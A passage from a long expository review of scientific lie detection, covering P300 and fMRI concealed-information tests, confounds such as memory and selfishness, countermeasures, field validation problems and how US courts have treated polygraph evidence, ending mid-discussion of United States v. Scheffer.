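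The researchers then gave the wrongly flagged parolee two more tests. The software again classified him as knowing about the robbery, though he did not. When they tested him on his own crime, which involved a stolen dog, the result was indeterminate. His recordings looked abnormal, and the researchers could not explain why. They concluded that the method was not yet robust enough for detecting crime.

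*Classification accuracy of the event-related potentials-based Brain Fingerprinting* (Afzali, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared groups of more similar size. The method correctly classified 15 of 16 people tested on events from their own lives and 14 of 15 tested on events from someone else's. Across the three New Zealand studies, the method identified 26 of 27 people with the knowledge and cleared 38 of 44 without it.

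These figures are the best independent support for brain fingerprinting, and far better than people achieve by watching and listening. But Farwell had trained the testers, and his company leased them the equipment and software. In the 2022 studies, the researchers also showed participants who had the knowledge a list of the critical items before the test, to make sure they remembered the items. Nobody could do that with a suspect who denies knowing anything, so Rosenfeld's objection about rehearsal applies too.

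### The complex trial protocol

Rosenfeld defends P300 testing but makes more modest claims for it. His group found that people could defeat the older three-item test with simple tricks, and in 2008 the group introduced a new version called the complex trial protocol.

In the older test, the suspect has to decide whether each word is a target while he may also be recognising it from the crime. Rosenfeld's group thought that this divided his attention and made the P300 smaller. The new version separates the two tasks. First a critical or irrelevant item appears, and the suspect presses a button to show that he has seen it. One to two seconds later, a string of digits appears, and he presses one of two other buttons to show whether it is the target string, such as 11111. Occasional surprise questions about the first item check that he is reading it.

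In the first experiment, the test detected 11 of 12 people hiding knowledge of their own birth date. A mock theft tested the method more fairly, because the experimenters never named the stolen item beforehand. The test detected 10 of the 12 thieves who simply tried to hide their knowledge and wrongly flagged one of 12 innocent people. With so few thieves, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 52% and 98%.

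In another experiment, students planned a mock terrorist attack, choosing from a list of cities, dates and methods. The test identified all 12 planners and cleared all 12 people in a control group. The researchers then analysed the data as if they did not know the plot's details, by checking whether one item evoked a much larger P300 than the rest. They still identified 10 of the 12 planners, with no false alarms. Police trying to prevent an attack would need this kind of analysis, since they would not know the target city in advance.

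An independent group led by Gáspár Lukács detected more than 90% of people who had the concealed knowledge when the critical item was known in advance. Farwell and colleagues, who favour a rival method, put the protocol's overall error rate across a series of studies at 15% when people did not use tricks to beat the test and 29% when they did.

Rosenfeld acknowledges the remaining problems in a 2019 review. Many crimes do not provide enough secret details for a proper test, and police may not want to do the work of finding them or learn to record EEG. Lukács's group found a trick that weakens the version of the test for unknown plots, and researchers have not agreed on the best way to measure the P300. Rosenfeld still thinks juries should be able to consider P300 results alongside fingerprints and DNA, as evidence of what a person recognises.

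### India's brain-signature profiling

Some EEG methods do not use the P300. The 2026 study by Bratu and colleagues measured theta waves during instructed lies. Forensic laboratories in India have used Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling, which the neuroscientist Champadi Raman Mukundan developed. The suspect sits silently and listens to short statements about the crime, many of them in the first person, such as "I bought the poison". Software then searches for patterns of electrical activity that supposedly occur when a person remembers taking part in an event, but not when they only know about it.

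This is a much bolder claim than Farwell's or Rosenfeld's. If it were true, the method could distinguish a robber from the shopkeeper he threatened, which a P300 test cannot do. Mukundan and colleagues published an account of the method in 2017. The method relies on a different signal from the P300, so the evidence for the P300 does not apply to it. To support the claim, researchers would have to compare people who did something with people who watched them do it or learned every detail afterwards. Showing that the method can tell guilty people from people who know nothing would not be enough. Since the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka*, Indian police have not been allowed to force suspects to take the test.

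## Whether the signals mark lying or something that accompanies it

Farwell and Rosenfeld say that their brainwave tests detect recognition, but No Lie MRI and Cephos sold their scans as tests for lies. Critics of the scans accept that brain activity tends to change when people give false answers, but doubt that the lie itself causes the change. People who lie are usually also remembering something, paying attention to it and thinking about what they stand to gain, but honest people may be doing the same.

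### From an active region to a lie

Suppose a man in a scanner denies a theft, and part of his prefrontal cortex becomes more active than it was when he answered neutral questions. The case against him goes like this:

1. In experiments, this region was more active when people lied than when they told the truth.
2. The region was more active when this man denied the theft.
3. He was therefore lying.

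The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true, because the first premise doesn't rule out that something other than lying also activates the region. A doctor who diagnosed malaria from a fever alone would be making the same mistake, since other illnesses also cause fever.

Reverse inference means inferring a particular mental process from activity in a brain region. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, explains that this inference is not deductively valid but can still provide some evidence. The evidence is stronger when the region responds more selectively to that process.

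We can quantify this with the odds formula used earlier for lie detectors. Suppose a brain region becomes active during 80% of lies and 20% of truthful answers to neutral questions. Activity there would seem to multiply the odds of a lie by 0.8 / 0.2, or four. But an accusation of theft may catch an innocent man's attention, and the region might then become active during 60% of truthful denials. In that case, activity would multiply the odds by only 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3. An experiment that compared lies only with truthful answers to neutral questions would not reveal this difference.

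Some brain regions are selective enough for reverse inference to work well. In *Using Imaging to Identify Deceit* (2009), by Bizzi, Hyman and colleagues, the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher describes an experiment in which people imagined either a famous person or a familiar place. Knowing that these were the only two possibilities, she could tell which one a person was imagining in over 80% of trials by looking at the signals from one area that responds mainly to faces and another that responds mainly to places.

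The brain regions that recur in studies of lying are also involved in planning, holding information in mind, suppressing actions and paying attention, as Wagner, Bonnie and colleagues (2016) note in *fMRI and Lie Detection*. In 2011, an article in The New York Times claimed, based on activity in one of these regions, the insula, that people love their iPhones. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists wrote to the newspaper to object that insula activity could reflect any of several mental processes.

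### Responses without a lie

If a response marks lying, it should disappear when nobody lies. *fMRI investigation of the cognitive structure of the Concealed Information Test* (Hakun, Seelig and colleagues, 2008) tested this on three women in Langleben's laboratory. Each secretly wrote down a number from 3 to 8 and put the paper in her pocket. In the scanner, she first denied having each number that appeared, so she lied about one and told the truth about the others. In another task, she saw the same numbers without being asked a question or having to press a button. In a third, she had to say whether each number was greater than 10.

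When the women just looked at the numbers, the secret one still produced a distinct response, in almost the same frontal and parietal areas as when they lied about it. In the third task, one woman's brain responded to the secret number as before, but in the other two most of the response disappeared, perhaps because the new question distracted them.

The study tested only three women, and they always did the lying task first, so they may have kept thinking of the number as something to hide. Hakun and colleagues doubted this, because two of the women no longer showed the full pattern in the greater-than-10 task, which also followed the lying task. But if that task distracted them, it could also have distracted them from hiding the number. The researchers had no obvious reason to want this result, since No Lie MRI helped to fund the study. The result also affects the 2016 comparison with the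 polygraph, in which volunteers hid a number in nearly the same way.

Gamer, Klimecki and colleagues (2012), in *fMRI-activation patterns in the detection of concealed information*, describe a larger experiment in which participants told no lies. Each of the 23 participants chose an envelope, memorised the jack of spades and the €20 note inside, and hid both in a pocket. Shortly before the scan, they also memorised a king of spades and a €100 note. They then watched a series of cards and banknotes and pressed the same button for every one to confirm that it had appeared.

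The hidden card and note produced a stronger response than unfamiliar ones on both sides of the lower frontal lobe, including parts of the insula, and in two other areas. They also produced larger skin conductance reactions. The researchers compared these results with those of their earlier study, in which participants had to conceal what they knew and choose between buttons, and found the same frontal response in both. The difference between responses to hidden and unfamiliar items did not vary significantly between the studies in any region. A small frontal area responded more when participants had to choose, but only at a looser statistical threshold.

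Rarity could explain part of the response, since the hidden items appeared less often than the unfamiliar ones. But the king and the €100 note were just as rare and generally produced weaker responses. Gamer and colleagues think the difference comes from memory, because people had handled the hidden items and learned them more thoroughly.

The experimenters had told participants to keep the hidden items secret, so the experiment did not remove every thought of concealment, but participants deceived nobody by pressing a button to confirm that a picture had appeared. The results make it hard to treat the same frontal response in other experiments as a sign of lying. In Kozel's mock theft, for example, participants had picked up and hidden only one of the two objects, so they would remember it better than the other even if they admitted taking it.

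### Honest answers from dishonest people

A defender of fMRI might object that lies told to please an experimenter are too weak to produce a distinctive signal. Greene and Paxton (2009), in *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*, gave people a chance to lie for money. They told participants the study was about the paranormal ability to predict the future. Participants predicted computerised coin flips, winning between $3 and $7 for each correct prediction and losing money for each wrong one. In some rounds they recorded their prediction in advance. In others they only reported afterwards whether it had been right, so they could cheat.

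Honest people should be right about half the time. The researchers classified 14 of the 35 participants as dishonest because they claimed improbably high success rates, averaging 84%. They classified another 14, who averaged 52%, as honest and the remaining seven as ambiguous.

Among the dishonest participants, telling the truth seemed to take more effort than lying. Parts of their prefrontal cortex were more active when they claimed a win they could have invented than when they reported a win the computer could check, which fits the theory that lying takes effort. But the extra activity was stronger and more widespread when they admitted a loss they could have lied about. They also took longer to admit these losses, averaging 800 milliseconds, compared with 611 when they had no chance to cheat.

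Greene and Paxton found no difference in these control regions when they compared this group's claimed wins directly with its admitted losses. This is not an entirely fair test of the effort theory. About half of all predictions should have been right by chance, so only about four in ten of the claimed wins were lies, and the honest wins would have diluted any signal from the dishonest ones. Greene and Paxton suggest that the activity may come from deciding whether to lie, whichever way the decision goes, or from trying to resist temptation. Their experiment could not separate these processes from lying or identify individual lies.

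Honest participants showed no extra activity when they admitted losses, but they did show extra activity in another part of the prefrontal cortex when they truthfully reported wins that they could have invented. Greene and Paxton speculate that this activity reflects pride or self-doubt about accepting money they had won honestly.

The strongest result for lie detection was a formula, based on activity in five brain regions, that accounted for 79% of the variation in how often 35 people claimed to win. The researchers chose the formula's final measurements from 20 candidates using the same people and did not test it on anyone else, which usually makes a formula look better than it is. If the result holds for other people, scans might help to identify those who are willing to cheat, even if they cannot show which statements are false.

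Later work suggests that the meaning of the signal depends on the person. *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty* (Abe, 2020) discusses a study by Speer and colleagues in which control regions seemed to help generally honest people to cheat and generally dishonest people to be honest. *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating*, by the same team, argues that people need control to go against their own inclination. If so, a brain-scan test that uses control activity as a sign of lying could classify a habitual cheat's true statements as lies and his lies as true.

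### A lie predictor that also predicts selfishness

In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a brain-based lie detector's success comes from something other than lying. They scanned 40 people in China who could choose whether to lie, and analysed 33 of them. The other seven made nearly the same choice every time in at least one task, which left too little variation to predict.

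Each participant played the sender in a game with two ways of dividing money. Option A might give the sender $10 and another player, the receiver, $7, while option B reversed the amounts. The receiver chose between the options without seeing the amounts, guided only by the sender's message. The researchers told senders that receivers followed the message in 78% of cases.

The game had two versions:

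| | Selfish message | Generous message |
|---|---|---|
| Deception task | "Option A will earn you more money than B" (a lie) | "Option B will earn you more money than A" (true) |
| Control task | "I prefer that you choose option A" (no lie) | "I prefer that you choose option B" (no lie) |

The players, choices and payments were the same in both versions, but in the control task the sender could be selfish without making a false claim about the receiver's earnings. Senders recommended the selfish option 61.9% of the time in the control task and 54.6% of the time when doing so meant lying.

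The researchers trained a predictor on scans of 32 of the 33 people who did the deception task, tested it on the remaining person, and repeated this until they had tested everyone. When given one image averaged over a person's lies and another averaged over their truths, the predictor identified which was which for 78.8% of people. It did much worse on single choices, with an AUC of 0.566, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

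They then applied the same predictor, without retraining it, to the control task, in which nobody lied. It distinguished selfish from generous choices for 69.7% of people, and its AUC on single choices was 0.554. Neither figure differed significantly from the corresponding result for lies. With only 33 people, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the predictor was clearly using a signal that also accompanies honest selfishness. It did no better than chance at distinguishing lies from selfish choices in the control task.

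The usual way of reporting accuracy would have hidden this problem, because the predictor looked like a weak but genuine lie detector when judged only on lies and truths. Any classifier trained on such examples can make the same mistake, including the linear probes that researchers use to detect lying from the internal activations of AI models.

### Subtracting the shared signal

Lee and colleagues next tried to remove the part of the signal that came from selfishness. Their predictor multiplies the activity in each voxel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The weights form a list, **b**. The researchers used the control task to calculate a second list, **c**, which shows how strongly activity in each voxel rises or falls with selfish choices.

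Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives **b · c**. If this is above zero, the predictor tends to score selfish choices higher than generous ones, even when neither is a lie. The correction subtracts a multiple of **c** from the weights:

**b′ = b − k × (b · c / c · c) × c**

If k is 1, **b′ · c** is exactly zero. In practice, the researchers adjust k so that the link with selfishness also disappears in people whose scans they left out of training.

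For example, suppose a brain has two voxels with weights (3, 1), and a selfish choice raises the activity in both by one unit, so **c** is (1, 1). The choice scores 3 + 1 = 4. With k set to 1, the correction changes the weights to (1, −1), and the same choice scores zero. A lie that raises the activity in the first voxel by two units and in the second by one scores 7 before the correction and 1 after it, because most of its original score came from the signal it shares with selfish choices.

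On the real data, the correction almost eliminated the link with selfish choices, and the AUC for lies against truths fell only from 0.566 to 0.560. The researchers also tried three simpler methods, such as leaving out the voxels most strongly linked to selfishness. These also removed the shared signal, but they reduced accuracy more.

A predictor that is no longer linked with selfishness could still fail to tell a lie from a selfish but honest choice, so Lee and colleagues tested this directly. They compare the problem to a pregnancy test, which can give a false positive because it detects a hormone that some rare cancers also raise. Their corrected predictor distinguished lies from selfish choices with an AUC of 0.533, which was significantly better than chance. None of the other methods did significantly better than chance.

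An AUC of 0.533 is far too low for judging anyone's honesty, but it suggests that the brain's response to these lies contains something besides selfishness. After the correction, one visual area no longer predicted lies at all, while parts of the superior frontal gyrus and anterior cingulate still did, though less well.

The remaining signal may still not reflect lying itself. Lee and colleagues point out that only the deception task required people to think about whether a message was true. Some of the signal could come from thinking about that, from holding back a response or from worrying about the impression they made. Each possibility would need its own control task.

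### Whether a marker has to be unique to lying

Defenders of lie detection can argue that a marker need not be unique to lying, provided that the test rules out its other causes. They can point to pregnancy tests, which are useful even though pregnancy is not the only cause of the hormone they detect. Hakun and colleagues make the related point that a test comparing a possible lie with a known truth controls for other responses better when the two questions match more closely.

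The concealed information test comes closest to meeting this condition, because neither fear nor tiredness should make one item stand out to someone who knows nothing about the crime. It is meant to detect the memory effects that confound a test for lies, so the results of Gamer and colleagues count in its favour.

Brain activity taken as a sign of guilt may instead reflect innocent knowledge of the crime. *Memory detection using fMRI* (2015) tested this with a realistic mock crime. One group planned the crime, another carried it out, and a third, innocent group learned half the relevant details in a neutral setting. Familiar details increased activity in much the same brain regions in all three groups, and by similar amounts. Innocent people who knew the details therefore ran a high risk of failing the test.

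A more complex analysis, of patterns across many voxels, did find some difference between people who had carried out the crime and innocent people who knew about it. This might eventually help to distinguish a robber from a witness. But, as with the behavioural cues to lying, a difference between groups may be too small to show which group one suspect belongs to.

People can also think they recognise something they have never encountered. Wagner and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which the brain responded similarly when people correctly recognised a face and when they wrongly believed they had seen it before. The psychologist Elizabeth Phelps, another contributor to the collection by Bizzi and colleagues, warns that imagination can have a similar effect. Some brain areas important for memory, including the hippocampus, do not distinguish events people experienced from events they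 only imagined. An innocent suspect may have pictured the crime many times since the police accused him.

The defenders' argument therefore works for the concealed information test if the details have stayed secret, but the test then supports a claim about recognition, not lying. To show that a signal marks lying, researchers would need to compare each lie with a truth that is equally memorable, tempting and worrying. When Lee and colleagues matched the temptation, little signal remained to distinguish lies from selfish choices made honestly.

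### The same fault in arousal and demeanour

The polygraph relies on the same kind of inference, but from arousal rather than activity in a brain region. Kanwisher expects anyone suspected of a serious crime to be extremely anxious, guilty or not. This anxiety would affect a brain scan too, so measuring the brain instead of the skin does not remove the problem.

An observer who takes a tense face as a sign of lying can be misled by an honest speaker's fear, just as someone using an instrument can.

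Brain scans have one advantage over skin conductance: they measure thousands of voxels at once, and lying may affect some of them differently from fear or selfishness. Skin conductance gives a single number at any moment, so if fear and lying both raise it, no correction can separate them. If the formula of Lee and colleagues were applied to a single measurement with k set to 1, it would subtract the entire signal.

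## Whether laboratory accuracy holds outside the laboratory

Most participants in brain-imaging studies of lying have been healthy young adults telling small lies on request. Critics doubt that the accuracy of these experiments carries over to criminal suspects. Some defenders expect serious lies to be easier to detect, in which case the laboratory figures would understate accuracy outside the laboratory. Langleben's group made this argument about its playing-card experiment.

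The first fMRI study of deception scanned ten intelligent young men as they answered questions about their day, such as whether they had drunk coffee, according to *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature of Lying in Offenders* (2016). Outside the laboratory, the person tested might be a bookkeeper who stole from her employer six years ago. She decided for herself to lie about it, and she has since told her story to auditors, her husband and a lawyer. She is ashamed of the theft and could go to prison for it.

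### How a suspect's lie differs from a student's

In many laboratory studies, participants lie because the experimenter tells them to, whereas people outside the laboratory usually lie without being told to. Wagner and colleagues report that many researchers doubt whether people who obey an instruction to lie are lying at all. Langleben and Moriarty (2012), in *Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection*, agree that the experimenter's approval makes a study much less realistic, although Langleben is one of the method's main developers.

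The evidence that choosing to lie changes the signal is mostly indirect. When Greene and Paxton let people cheat for money, the dishonest participants' control regions were also active when they told the truth. Temptation may have caused that activity, and an experiment that dictates every answer removes it. Lee and colleagues also let participants choose, and their predictor did far worse on single choices than the card experiment's model on instructed lies. But the card experiment had the flaw with the buttons, so how much of the difference comes from choice is unknown.

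The evidence about rehearsal is better. *Neural correlates of different types of deception* (Ganis, Kosslyn and colleagues, 2003) compared memorised lies that fitted into a coherent story with spontaneous lies that did not. The memorised lies produced more activity in the right front of the brain, and the spontaneous ones produced more in the anterior cingulate and in visual areas at the back. The anterior cingulate is one of the three regions in which Kozel's method counts active voxels, so a well-prepared liar might get a lower score. The experiment can't show whether memorising the lies or fitting them into a story made the difference.

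Both kinds of lie did produce more activity than telling the truth in several of the same brain areas, including the front of the prefrontal cortex on both sides. A detector based on those areas might therefore still catch rehearsed lies. Morgan et al. (2009) describe two groups of researchers. One is looking for a single "neural signature" of deception, while the other, which includes Ganis's team, argues that different kinds of lie involve different brain networks. If the second group is right, a detector built for one kind of lie may miss another.

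Practice also removes the delay that usually accompanies a lie. Gamer and Ambach describe an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which a short training session made the response times for lies and truths indistinguishable, and the bookkeeper has had six years to practise.

Researchers know less about the effect of time. Over the years a liar gets more practice, and memories of the event fade, which matters for tests of recognition. The P300 response to a thief's face had already become less reliable after a week. In a mock crime described in *Information Exposure, Presentation Modality, and Cognitive Mechanisms of Countermeasures* (Winograd, 2013), people remembered central details better than peripheral ones. An examiner with an old case would therefore do best to ask about central details, but newspapers are also most likely to have reported those. When Winograd gave innocent participants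 the details of the crime, the test could not distinguish them from guilty ones.

Emotion could cause a test to wrongly flag a truth or miss a lie. A test that responds to effort may classify a painful truth as a lie, and Farah and colleagues cite an EEG study that found this kind of effect. Emotion also changes the brain activity involved in memory and self-control, so a detector developed on lies about playing cards might miss a lie about something shameful.

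The defenders' best evidence concerns the fear of being caught. In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow* (2013), Sip, Carmel and colleagues scanned people who had taken part in a mock crime. Brain activity differed more between lies and truths when participants believed that a lie detector was switched on. This suggests that lies might be easier to detect in real suspects, who know they are being tested, than in students. However, the participants had far less at stake than a suspect facing prison. The result also concerns differences between a person's own lies and truths, so it does not show how a frightened innocent person would compare with a guilty one.

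An innocent suspect may also respond to the questioner. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen warn that a questioner who expects guilt may show this expectation through tone of voice or manner, which could affect the suspect's brain activity. A computer can present questions without any tone, but a suspect will usually still know what the police think of him.

### Different people

Suspects also differ from students in ways unrelated to the lie. Many offenders have antisocial personality disorder, which is related to psychopathy and has habitual deceit as a core feature. Jiang and colleagues (2013) studied 32 such offenders in *A functional MRI study of deception among offenders with antisocial personality disorders*. According to Farah and colleagues, a large proportion of them did not show the usual prefrontal response when they lied on instruction.

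Other studies of psychopathy have mostly found similar results. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* cites two studies in which psychopathic people had less activity in the upper outer prefrontal cortex when they lied, which could mean that they had more practice. A third study did not find this reduction. PsyPost reports in *New neuroimaging research helps explain why psychopaths lie effortlessly* that psychopathy was associated with reduced brain activity in 67 male prisoners who played a coin-prediction game. A test that takes effort as the sign of a lie may therefore work worst on some of the people the police most want to test. Farah and colleagues add that old age, schizophrenia, post-traumatic stress and high anxiety can also affect brain scans.

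Laboratory studies can also exclude people who do not cooperate. In *Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information* (2004), Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues dropped six of 39 participants from one experiment, four for blinking too much and two for not following instructions. A police examiner would have no result for such people, and guilty suspects have more reason than innocent ones to blink or ignore instructions.

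Rosenfeld and colleagues knew of only one published field study of P300 tests, in which accuracy was close to chance, although many laboratories at the time claimed 85% to 95%. Farwell later reported perfect results on real crimes, so the field evidence is scarce and contradictory.

### Confessions as an answer key

Researchers could avoid all these differences by studying real suspects, but then they usually wouldn't know for certain who was guilty, as they do in an experiment where someone takes a ring. They would have to rely on the investigation, and a confession often seems to be the best proof available. But a failed polygraph test can lead to a confession, so the people whose guilt researchers can confirm are mostly those the test has already caught.

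Suppose examiners give a polygraph test to 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects, and 60 of the guilty fail while 70 of the innocent pass. The examiners press everyone who fails for a confession, and half of the guilty ones confess. Guilty people who pass go home, and only 5% of them ever confess.

Proof that a suspect is innocent comes when someone else confesses. Suppose this happens in half of the cases where an innocent suspect passes the test, because the police keep looking, but in only 10% of the cases where he fails, because they think they have found the culprit.

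| Suspects | Number tested | Number confirmed by a confession |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty, failed the test | 60 | 30 |
| Guilty, passed the test | 40 | 2 |
| Innocent, failed the test | 30 | 3 |
| Innocent, passed the test | 70 | 35 |

A researcher who studies only the confirmed cases will find that the polygraph correctly classified 30 of 32 guilty suspects (94%) and 35 of 38 innocent ones (92%), although the true figures are 60% and 70%. Even a coin toss would have an apparent sensitivity of about 91%, because 50 of the 100 guilty suspects would fail, of whom 25 would confess, and the other 50 would pass, of whom only two or three would confess.

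These confession rates are invented, and the bias would be smaller if the police investigated everyone equally hard whatever the test result. But a test's mistakes are always less likely to be discovered than its correct results.

Asking new experts to score the charts without knowing the outcome does not solve the problem. They see only charts from confirmed cases, so nearly all of the guilty people's charts looked deceptive to the first examiner. New experts who use the same scoring rules will mostly agree with him.

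Farah and colleagues note that polygraph errors have led honest people to confess to things they did not do. Researchers who took such a confession as proof of guilt would count the polygraph's error as a correct result.

The National Research Council's median AUC of 0.89 for real cases is therefore weaker support for the polygraph than it looks, to the extent that those studies relied on confessions. Researchers could limit their studies to cases settled by physical evidence, such as DNA or a camera recording. But police tend to use the polygraph when they lack such evidence, so cases with both are few and probably unusual.

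There is even less field evidence for brain scans. When a federal judge considered Laken's scans in 2010, the method's error rate outside the laboratory was unknown.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is anything a tested person does to spoil the result. The National Research Council called countermeasures a serious threat to the polygraph because people can deliberately alter every signal it records. The Council did not know whether the same was true of EEG, and Rosenfeld's group investigated that question.

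In the group's first experiment, the P300 test identified nine of the 11 participants (82%) who hid their knowledge of a mock crime, but only two of the 11 (18%) who had also learned a countermeasure.

The second experiment tested the same people three times. The test detected 92% of them in the first week and 50% in the second, when they used a countermeasure. In the third week they did not use the countermeasure, but the test still detected only 58%. Their much slower responses revealed the countermeasure in the second week, but their response times looked normal in the third, so an examiner would have had no warning.

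Brain scans are also vulnerable to countermeasures. In 2011 Giorgio Ganis and colleagues reported an fMRI test that detected participants' hidden knowledge of their own birth dates with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 33% when participants used a simple countermeasure. It left traces elsewhere in the brain, which an examiner could look for.

Ganis's group then tried purely mental countermeasures, which are harder to spot. Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests*, scanned 20 people in three conditions: having no secret, concealing a number, and concealing it using countermeasures they had only just learned.

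The researchers concluded that the tricks defeated analyses of selected brain regions but perhaps not analyses of the whole brain. The tricks lowered the AUC for telling people with the secret from people without it from 0.85 to 0.63 when the analysis used seven chosen regions, but only from 0.80 to 0.79 when it used the whole brain.

That second comparison flatters the whole-brain method. To get the 0.79, the researchers trained the classifier on scans of people using these same countermeasures, so it may have learned to recognise the countermeasures themselves. An examiner would not know which trick a suspect had prepared. In a more realistic analysis, the researchers trained the classifier only on people who used no tricks. They then set a threshold at which 20% of people without the secret would be flagged:

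| Brain activity used | AUC without countermeasures | AUC with them | Caught without countermeasures | Caught with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of each of seven regions | 0.84 | 0.71 | 80% | 61% |
| Individual voxels in those regions | 0.84 | 0.68 | 75% | 37% |
| Voxels across the whole brain | 0.79 | 0.73 | 65% | 42% |

The fall in the whole-brain AUC was not statistically significant, but a study of 20 people could easily miss a real fall. Hsu told Neuroscience News that none of the participants were "seasoned liars or criminals" (*Brain imaging lie detector can be beaten with simple techniques*).

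Countermeasures also work against brain scans of memory. Hsu and colleagues describe a study by Uncapher and colleagues in which software classified scans by whether the person recognised a face. Its accuracy was well above chance, but fell to chance when participants used mental tricks.

These results matter most when a suspect arranges his own test to prove his honesty, because he can prepare for as long as he likes. With the whole-brain method and no countermeasures, a pass multiplies the odds that someone has the secret by 0.35 / 0.80, or about 0.44. If people with the secret use countermeasures, the factor is 0.58 / 0.80, or about 0.73, so a pass should lower suspicion only slightly.

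Researchers have tried to design tests that resist countermeasures. One of these, Rosenfeld's complex trial protocol, has withstood various countermeasures in several studies, according to *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain-based feedback concealed information test* (2022). By Farwell's count, however, its error rate still roughly doubled when people tried to beat it.

*Countering Countermeasures* (Bowman, Filetti and colleagues, 2014) proposes showing the items so quickly that people barely perceive the ones that mean nothing to them. Most countermeasures require a person to identify an item and then react to it, and this speed leaves little time to do so.

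An examiner could also look for signs of cheating, such as the slow answers in Rosenfeld's second experiment. But an innocent person who distrusts the test might try to influence it too, so these signs don't show that someone is guilty.

In partial defence of fMRI, Farah and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of countermeasures is no reason to reject a method, since people look for ways around every kind of lie detection. They would judge a method by how easy its countermeasures are and how well they work. That standard is fair. The older P300 test and the region-based scans do badly by it, because volunteers defeated them after brief instruction, while the complex trial protocol does better.

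### The proposed validation trial

Both critics and defenders of brain scans have called for large, realistic trials. Farah and colleagues endorse the kind of real-world validation that Peter Imrey of the Cleveland Clinic proposed in an unpublished manuscript. Langleben and Moriarty are more specific and call for a series of trials like those for a new drug or medical device.

Some of the trials would test the same lie on people who differ in age, sex, mental ability and use of common medications. Others would vary the lie, including what participants stood to gain or lose, while using similar people. Researchers would measure how often the scans miss liars and flag honest people, how well they resist countermeasures, and whether they do better than the polygraph. Each study might need only 30 to 100 participants, but the whole programme would need hundreds and cost millions of dollars.

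Because the base rate matters so much, Langleben and Moriarty also want trials with a few liars among many honest people. They doubt any lie detector will ever be good enough for screening, but think fMRI might help in criminal cases.

Trials with so few liars would need to be larger than the smallest ones proposed. If a study of 100 people included ten liars and the scan detected nine of them, the scan's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

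The two groups disagree about when to start real-world trials. Farah and colleagues would first remove the confounds, such as memory and attention, then test the method with countermeasures and more varied people. They would pay for a full real-world trial only if the method passed. Langleben and Moriarty would not wait for these steps, arguing that a test can be useful before anyone understands it, just as doctors prescribe antidepressants without knowing exactly how they work.

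The comparison with antidepressants is reasonable if the trials cover the conditions in which people will use the test. But Langleben and Moriarty accept that error rates may vary with the type of question or lie. Without a theory of why the scan works, researchers would have to measure its accuracy again for each new use, so Farah's order seems to require less work in the long run.

The immediate obstacle to further testing was a lack of money. In 2012 Langleben and Moriarty wrote that fMRI lie detection was stuck between the first and second of the three phases of clinical testing, and that the companies selling it could not afford the third. The US National Institutes of Health did not regard deception as a health problem. Congress had given $5 million to a centre for deception detection at the University of South Carolina, but Langleben and Moriarty could find no peer-reviewed papers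 on lie detection from it. A $10 million MacArthur Foundation project on law and neuroscience had paid for basic research such as Greene and Paxton's but had not tested the method for practical use.

Even with more money, researchers would have to trade realism against certainty about who is lying. They cannot ethically threaten volunteers with prison, and they seldom know for sure which suspects facing prison are lying. The best compromise is probably an experiment like Levine's trivia game, in which people decide for themselves whether to cheat for money and the researchers can find out who did. A trial could scan hundreds of participants in such a game, including many who never cheated, and offer a large reward for beating the test.

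Langleben's group did later carry out one part of the plan, the comparison with the polygraph, but without any honest participants.

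## How courts have ruled on lie detection evidence

Judges have to rule on lie detection evidence before researchers have run the large trials they want. Since the 1920s, people have offered courts lie detector results, usually to show that they or their witnesses were telling the truth. Most American judges have refused to let juries hear these results.

### The rules of evidence

The best-known American test for scientific evidence comes from a case about a lie detector. James Frye confessed to murdering a Washington doctor, then withdrew the confession. The psychologist William Marston measured Frye's blood pressure while questioning him and concluded that his denials were true, but the trial judge would not let Marston testify. In 1923 an appeal court agreed with the judge, holding that a scientific technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs."

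Under the Frye standard, the judge defers to the scientists in a field, so the choice of field can decide the case. For example, polygraph examiners accept the comparison question test, but Ben-Shakhar says most researchers do not.

In 1993 the US Supreme Court replaced the Frye standard in federal courts with the Daubert standard, which requires judges to assess the science themselves. They consider whether the technique can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it. No single factor is decisive. Many states have adopted Daubert, while others still use Frye.

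In federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has also stated that the side offering the expert must convince the judge that each condition is more likely than not to be met. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury, as matters of how much weight to give the evidence. The change could determine whether a jury hears about a lie detection test with an unknown error rate.

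A judge can still exclude evidence that meets Rule 702. Rule 403 allows this when the danger that the evidence will mislead the jury, cause unfair prejudice or waste time substantially outweighs its value as proof.

### The polygraph from Frye to Scheffer

Courts applied the Frye standard to the polygraph for decades and nearly always excluded it. In 1997, in *United States v. Cordoba*, the federal appeals court for the western states dropped its general ban on polygraph evidence because the Daubert standard required judges to examine the science in each case. Two years later, in the same case, it upheld a judge's decision to exclude the defendant's test. The court said that the polygraph's error rate in real life was unknown and would be hard to determine.

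The Supreme Court considered polygraph evidence in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). Edward Scheffer was an airman who worked undercover on drug investigations. An air force polygraph examiner found no sign of deception when Scheffer denied using drugs, but a urine test found methamphetamine. Scheffer wanted to introduce the polygraph result at his court-martial, but the military's rules of evidence prohibited it. He argued that the ban violated his constitutional right to present a defence.

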